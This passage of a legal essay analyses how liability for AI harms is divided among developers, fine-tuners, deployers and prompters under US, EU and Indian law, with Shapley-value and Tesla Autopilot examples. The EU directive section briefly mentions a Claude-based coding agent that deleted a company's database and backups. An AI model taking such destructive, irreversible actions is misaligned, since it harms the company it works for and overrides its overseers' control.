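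Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That may be true, but it also supports the state's case, because a danger the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

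The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, they would owe a total of $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million misleading statements to individual users, they would owe $5 billion. The orders to change OpenAI's practices may matter more than either sum.

Florida's June 2026 suit is closer to ordinary injury law. Its claims include negligence and strict liability, and the state accuses OpenAI of building a product it knew was unsafe and marketing it as reliable. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the defendants are five OpenAI entities and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida alleges that the non-profit OpenAI foundation governs the organisation and publishes the specifications for how ChatGPT should behave.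 So even when one firm runs most of the pipeline, a claimant may have to work out which of its legal entities did what.

### An excuse that California bars

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This bars part of an obvious defence for the developer of an AI agent, that nobody told it to do what it did.

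Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A fine-tuner may not use "the model did it by itself" as a defence, but may argue that careful tests gave no sign of the danger. The law therefore rejects Matthias's conclusion that machine learning leaves nobody responsible, while allowing for his point that some behaviour is impossible to predict. Liability requires proof of negligence, a defect or some other legal ground.

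### The European Union's product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its developer as a manufacturer. It does not treat the content of a digital file, such as an e-book, as a product, a distinction much like the one in *Winter*.

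A component can be intangible, so a model can be one. If a manufacturer builds a defective model into a product and the model makes the product defective, the injured person can claim from both the manufacturer and the model's developer. Unlike Garcia, she does not have to show that the developer helped with the integration. The developer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions.

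The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company does not comply. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it becomes a manufacturer too. If product-safety law does not define a substantial modification, the directive supplies a test. The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Fine-tuning a general chatbot to recommend doses could easily meet this test.

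The modifier is not liable if it can prove that the defect lay in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but harder to apply to a fine-tuned model, which, Wang and colleagues argue, nobody can cleanly separate into parts. Since the fine-tuner has to prove the defence, it will often lose where the evidence is unclear. Testing the original model on the same questions would help it do so, as would keeping the changes in a separate add-on.

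Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, loss of property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work. Kumar and colleagues mention a coding agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, that deleted a company's database and its backups. They ask whether the AI company, the maker of the coding tool or the company that gave it access should be liable. The company that lost its database could not claim from any of them under the directive, and would have to rely on its contracts or on negligence. The European Commission had proposed another directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

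The directive would do little for the people harmed by the false photograph. It does not cover damage to the politician's reputation or copying of the photographer's picture. The politician could claim for a medically recognised psychological injury, but would have to show that a defect in the model or the service caused it. A model that anyone can use to fake a bribe might be defective if it lacked reasonable safeguards. The politician could make that argument against the deployer and perhaps the fine-tuner. The prompter made no product, so a claim against them would have to rest on other law.

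### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act mostly imposes duties on companies before anyone is injured. It gives most of them to the provider, the party that develops a system and offers it under its own name. Under Article 25, another party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these cases:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
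- it substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk
- it changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then no longer has a provider's duties for that system. It must still give the new provider the necessary information and technical access, unless it clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. When a company changes only the system's name, a contract can assign the duties differently.

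High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems used in areas such as education and justice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) shows that many AI agents fall outside these categories. In one example, Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal* and lost more than $1,000. Because that agent was not high-risk, someone who put their own name on it would not become a provider under Article 25.

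The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has delayed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The delay does not postpone the Product Liability Directive, but it may make some claims harder. Claimants can use a breach of mandatory safety rules as evidence of a defect, and the high-risk duties will not be mandatory until those dates.

General-purpose models have separate rules, which cover matters such as technical documentation and copyright. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. A common estimate of that computation is

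$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A fine-tuner who retrained all its weights would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of that.

Almost no fine-tuner comes close to the threshold. Someone who removed the model's safety training with a million tokens would use one fifteen-millionth of the original computation. The threshold measures how much training someone did, which is a reasonable way to decide who should document a model but a poor guide to the danger they added. The directive's test depends on new hazards, so the same fine-tuner could become a manufacturer under the directive without becoming a model provider under the AI Act. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may read the Act differently.

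### Open models

The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds an exempt AI model into a product it sells, the company is liable for the model's defects and the volunteers who made it are not. The exemption does not cover software supplied for a price, or in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than security and compatibility. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a large company gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

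Under the AI Act, the provider of an open general-purpose model is exempt from some documentation duties if it publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose a systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. The Commission does not consider a licence open if it restricts use by company size. Meta's Llama licences require a separate agreement from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so they would not count as open.

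The United States has no general exemption for open models, but the rule on components gives their developers some protection, because a developer that publishes weights usually takes no part in designing the products that others build with them. This does not excuse carelessness before the release. The developer knows it cannot withdraw the model afterwards, which is a reason to test it more thoroughly.

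### Dataset makers

Most of these laws barely mention the people who assemble training data. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check the quality of their data, but places no similar duty on whoever supplied it. AB 316 applies to people who develop, modify or use AI, and compiling a dataset may not count as any of these. The Product Liability Directive covers intangible components but does not count information as a product, so a claimant would have to argue that a dataset is more than information and is part of the finished model.

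India's Consumer Protection Act may reach further. Kumar and colleagues think data providers and model developers could count as manufacturers because they help create the product, while fine-tuners could count as sellers. They imagine a hospital whose diagnostic tool mistakes a cancer for a harmless growth because the training images did not represent the country's patients. The Act would let the patient bring a claim against everyone in the chain, but it does not explain how to treat overlapping roles. Kumar and colleagues have seen no AI-related consumer cases in India's courts, so their reading is untested.

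It makes sense to treat most dataset makers leniently, because someone who collects billions of web pages can rarely foresee a particular dosing error. But a company that sells labelled scans specifically for detecting cancer knows the use and the danger. If it labels tumours carelessly, an ordinary negligence claim may succeed even though no AI law mentions such companies. The developer that bought the scans may also have a claim under its contract.

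### Identifying the parties

All these rules assume that the injured person can find out who did what. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from public databases and compared 1,901 of them with companies' disclosures to American investors. An AI model read each record with its linked articles and assigned parties to three positions.

| Position | Definition in the study |
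|---|---|
| Deployer | Used the system under its own authority in the use that led to the harm |
| Provider | Developed the system and offered it under its own name or trademark |
| Upstream provider | Supplied the part that failed or through which the harm occurred |

Each position also got a status: "named", "described" for a specific but unnamed party such as "a US regional bank", or "unknown". A private individual's use counted as "personal use", so someone who made a revenge deepfake alone was not counted as a deployer. A second model recoded a sample. Agreement between the two models' codes was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

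Allmendinger and colleagues selected the 1,901 incidents for having a provider or deployer that files reports with the American securities regulator, so this sample cannot show how often each party is identifiable. In the full collection, 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use, or about 45%, had no named provider or deployer. Counting upstream providers as well would have added only 53 incidents to the 1,901, but this does not mean that upstream providers were rarely involved, because the count depends on which of them file with the regulator and on what journalists reported.

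In one incident, in December 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The records list Amazon as the deployer but omit the machine's manufacturer, which a worker would need to identify before bringing a product claim. Companies seldom volunteer such information, and fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents appeared in the companies' own reports.

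The new European directive offers a partial remedy. An injured person who cannot identify a manufacturer or another responsible company within the European Union can ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable. But this rule would not have covered Amazon in a case like the warehouse accident, because Amazon used the machine and did not sell it.

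## Dividing responsibility into shares

Even when an injured person can name every company in a pipeline, a court may have to decide how much each should pay. Measuring how much each company contributed to the harm seems a natural start. The but-for test gives only a yes or no for each company, so it cannot measure the size of a contribution. When there are many contributors, the answer can even be no for all of them.

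### When no single contribution is decisive

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on 100 photographs of a politician, any ten of which would be enough for it to learn the face. Removing any one photograph would leave 99, and the likeness would still appear. By the but-for test, none of the photographs caused the likeness, although the model learned the face only from them. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning there were more causes than the result needed.

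*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, discusses two simpler cases. In one, a candidate wins an election 11–0, so no single voter makes the difference. In the other, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so hers is not a but-for cause either. A deployer who says that users would have got the same picture from a competitor is in Suzy's position, because the deployer's system made the picture even if the competitor was ready to make it.

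Chockler and Halpern's solution is to ask whether a contribution would have been decisive if other things had been different. If it would, its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5, so each voter scores 1/6. If the result had been 6–5 from the start, *k* would be 0 and each of the six winning voters would score 1. Anything that was not a cause scores 0.

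Each of the 100 photographs becomes decisive only if the fine-tuner removes 90 others, leaving ten, so its score is 1/91. If the fine-tuner had collected only ten photographs, each would score 1.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this approach with legal scholar Richard Wright's test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Every photograph passes because it belongs to some group of ten that would have been enough. But Wright's test, like the but-for test, gives only a yes-or-no answer.

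Degrees of responsibility need not add up to one, so they are not shares. The 100 photographs' scores total about 1.1, and those of the six voters in the 6–5 election total 6. If a court charged each of those voters the loss multiplied by their score, it would collect six times the loss. The photograph example also oversimplifies the calculation. A real model's likeness improves gradually with more pictures, so there may be no threshold, such as the tenth photograph, at which the face appears.

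Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is a person's average degree of responsibility over all the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely each one seemed. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

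Under Chockler and Halpern's definitions, a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its side effects has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0. They note that a lawyer could argue for judging blame by what the doctor should have known, which might make the degree of blame high. AI developers should be judged by what they should have known too. Otherwise a developer could lower its degree of blame by not testing its model and so not learning what it could do.

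Neither measure includes intentions or what else the person could have done. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left both out, and say that moral questions seem to require them.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method in 1953 that does produce shares. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time and records how much each adds on joining. Each contributor's share is the average of these additions over every possible order:

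$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of contributors, *S* is the group that joined before contributor *i*, and *v* is the probability that a group produces the result.

Suppose a likeness of the politician can appear only with both the base model and the prompter. Together they produce one with probability 0.2, and adding the fine-tuner raises the probability to 0.8. The three contributors can join in six orders.

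| Order of joining | Base developer adds | Prompter adds | Fine-tuner adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer, prompter, fine-tuner | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Base developer, fine-tuner, prompter | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Prompter, base developer, fine-tuner | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Prompter, fine-tuner, base developer | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuner, base developer, prompter | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fine-tuner, prompter, base developer | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
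| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The three values add up to 0.8, the whole probability. A quicker calculation gives the same values. The base developer and the prompter could produce the first 0.2 without the fine-tuner, so they get 0.1 each. The other 0.6 requires all three, so each gets another 0.2.

An investigator could estimate these probabilities by running the same prompt a thousand times with the fine-tuner's add-on and a thousand times without it. The method is much harder to apply to training data. A hundred photographs can be added in about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ different orders, so researchers would have to rely on estimates, as they do when tracing outputs to training data.

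The fine-tuner made the likeness four times as probable but gets the smallest share, because the fine-tuner cannot produce the likeness without the other two, while they can sometimes produce it without the fine-tuner. Suppose the fine-tuner chose this face to ruin the politician, and the base developer had never heard of the politician. The shares would stay the same, because the formula divides causation without considering intention, knowledge or precautions, so they should not be read as shares of fault.

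Even as a measure of causation, the Shapley value depends on how one counts the parties. If the dataset maker is added as another indispensable contributor, the fine-tuner's share falls from 0.2 to 0.15, although the fine-tuner has done nothing differently. If one person does both the fine-tuning and the prompting, that person and the base developer get 0.4 each, whereas two people doing those jobs separately would get 0.5 between them.

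The deployer is harder to include because it contributed by not having a filter. Suppose a filter would have stopped nine in ten of these pictures. If the missing filter counts as a fourth contributor alongside the original three, the deployer's share is about 0.2 and the fine-tuner's is about 0.16. But many other people also failed to stop the picture, and nobody would include them all in the calculation. The deployer belongs there only if it should have had a filter, which the formula cannot determine.

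### How courts divide the damages

Under a rule called comparative fault, a judge or jury gives each party a percentage of the responsibility, based on how badly each behaved and what each caused. The claimant can get a percentage too, which reduces the award. In most American states, a claimant who was mostly at fault gets nothing.

If one party has no money, who pays depends on the liability rule as well as the percentages. Suppose a fake picture costs its victim $100,000, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the prompter, 25% to the fine-tuner and 15% to the deployer. The prompter is bankrupt. If liability is several, each party owes only its own share, and the victim gets $40,000. If it is joint and several, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from the deployer. The deployer can then bring a contribution claim against the others for their shares. It would recover $25,000 from the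 fine-tuner and nothing from the prompter, so it would pay $75,000 in total, although its own share was $15,000.

Some states take a middle course and divide the missing share among the parties who can pay, in proportion to their fault. The fine-tuner would then pay $62,500 and the deployer $37,500.

Joint and several liability protects a victim who did nothing wrong, but it encourages people to sue whichever party is richest. In an AI pipeline, this choice of rule may matter more than the percentages, since prompters are often anonymous or have little money. Hilbert would normally apply comparative fault and keep joint and several liability for harms that can't be cleanly divided. But most harmful outputs cause harm of this kind, as a fake picture does, so the exception could easily cover most cases.

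Companies can also divide the cost in advance through an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's liability. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, if they had used its built-in filters. An indemnity does not bind the victim, who can still sue anyone the law makes liable. It is also worth little if the company that gave it goes bankrupt. Because the terms depend on bargaining power, a large developer may be able to make a small deployer cover harms that were mostly the developer's fault.

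### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury had to divide responsibility between the user and the maker of an automated system. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo on 25 April 2019 with Autopilot on, a system that helps with steering, speed and braking but requires the driver's attention. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was badly injured.

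McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, but the jury could still assign him a share of the responsibility. In August 2025 it found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The verdict totaled $329 million (Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*), of which $129 million was compensation and $200 million was punitive damages, a penalty for especially bad conduct. Tesla owed 33% of the compensation, about $42.6 million, and all of the punitive damages. Together these came to about 74% of the total.

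In a motion asking the judge to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. That makes him a but-for cause, but it does not rule out Tesla as another. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom had said that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible. She pointed to his testimony that "he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision" (Stempel, 2025).

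Tesla had a better argument about the design. The victims' experts said the car should have blocked Autopilot on that kind of road, watched the driver with a camera and braked for objects outside its lane. Tesla replied that no car in 2019 had all these features, and that tests showed none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that a car which brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for hazards that do not exist. These are good objections to automatic braking but weaker ones to blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads, because blocking it would not have depended on stopping the car in time.

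It is unclear what the 33% measures. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla's appeal, points out that the jury heard only strict-liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness. The jurors therefore had to weigh a driver's carelessness against a car's defects. Their percentages are judgements about who should bear the loss, and nobody could check them by experiment as they could the probabilities in a Shapley calculation.

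The split would also have had a very different effect if McGee had been the one injured. As Marquette University Law School notes, most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver, and in most states a driver who was 67% responsible would collect nothing. An AI developer could likewise owe a third of the damages to a stranger harmed by a careless user, but owe nothing if the same defect harmed the user.

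Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending. A bill that would have limited the liability of makers of driving systems failed in a Florida Senate committee in March, but Electrek notes that the bill's sponsor can refile it.

The punitive damages are probably the most vulnerable part of the verdict. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that they are not available when someone else was mainly at fault. This is not very convincing, since a company that recklessly ignores a danger behaves just as badly whether or not its customer is careful. The foundation's argument that Tesla followed industry standards is stronger, because Florida law reserves punitive damages for extreme misconduct. A Florida appeals court also rejected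 punitive damages in a similar Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, in 2025.

Even if some punitive damages survive, their size may depend on Tesla's 33% share of responsibility. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Tesla counts only the compensation it owes, which gives a limit of about $128 million. Counting the full $129 million in compensation would raise the limit to $387 million, well above the punitive damages the jury awarded.

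### Funds and the Superfund model

Hilbert thinks it will be difficult to prove each party's share when different companies supply the data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it. He suggests borrowing from the Superfund law of 1980, which makes American companies pay to clean up hazardous waste. As he describes it, each party is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. Courts have usually been harsher, holding each polluter liable for the whole cleanup unless it can show a reasonable basis for dividing the cost.

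*Burlington Northern*, a 2009 Supreme Court case that Hilbert cites, is an example of such a basis. Two railway companies owned 19% of a polluted site. They had leased it to the polluter for 45% of the time the business operated, and the chemicals spilled on their land accounted for about two thirds of the contamination. The trial judge multiplied these figures to get about 6%, then raised it to 9% to allow for error. The Supreme Court upheld that share.

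An AI pipeline has no obvious equivalents of acres and years. A dataset maker could say that it supplied 19% of the training text, but that text might have caused none of the harmful answer or all of it. Hilbert himself warns against simply multiplying the contributions of different stages, because each stage shapes the later ones.

Putting the burden of proof on the companies still makes sense because they have the logs and test results that a victim lacks. A large developer could use them to show that a fine-tuner had removed its safeguards. But under the harsher rule that courts apply to polluters, a hobbyist who shared one add-on could owe the entire loss because she could not afford an expert. An AI version of the rule would need to exempt small contributors, and it should also exclude ordinary data creators, who did nothing comparable to dumping waste.

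A pooled fund avoids dividing responsibility. Hilbert mentions the American vaccine fund, funded by a tax on every dose, and the insurance pool that nuclear operators must join. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury. The United States also compensates some people if radiation exposure was at least as likely as not to have caused their illness.

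A fund like the one for vaccine injuries could pay people whom AI systems injure when the responsible party is unknown or bankrupt. A tax of one hundredth of a cent on each of a billion answers a day would raise $36.5 million a year, enough for 365 awards of $100,000. Deciding which injuries qualify would be harder, because a chatbot can give bad advice about almost anything, whereas vaccines cause a fairly short list of known reactions.

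The tax would also miss people who run downloaded models on their own computers, because nobody counts their outputs. And if every company paid the same rate, a careless one would save nothing by improving its model. Charging more for systems with worse safety records would help, and victims could keep the right to sue companies that were at fault. Hilbert also wants such funds to supplement fault-based liability rather than replace it.

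### The false photograph, party by party

The causal shares in the table below are for the politician's likeness and come from the three-contributor calculation. The liability column mostly follows American law, but the deployer's entry relies on the reasoning of the Munich court that held OpenAI liable for song lyrics.

| Party | Authorship | Direction | Endorsement | Foresight | Causal share | Likely liability |
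|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer | Author of the copied composition | None | None, even if the original credit line remains | None | None for the face, but large for the composition | None |
| Dataset maker | None | None | None | Some copying by models | Depends on whether other data would have served | For copying the original, unless an exception applies |
| Base developer | None | Shaped the model but not this picture | None of this picture | Some copying, and fakes in general | 0.3 | Probably for copying the original, unless an exception applies |
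| Fine-tuner | None | Chose the face | Of the adapted model, if released under a name | Fakes of this politician | 0.2 | Little, unless the fine-tuner helped with this lie or one like it |
| Deployer | None | None | Of the service, but not of the bribe story | Damaging fakes of this politician | About 0.2 if its missing filter counts, which lowers the other shares | For making the infringing copy, but probably not for defamation |
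| Prompter | Probably none | Asked for the bribe and approved the result | Vouched for the picture by publishing it as real | Knew the bribe was false, but probably not that the picture was a copy | 0.3 | For defamation and for publishing the copy |
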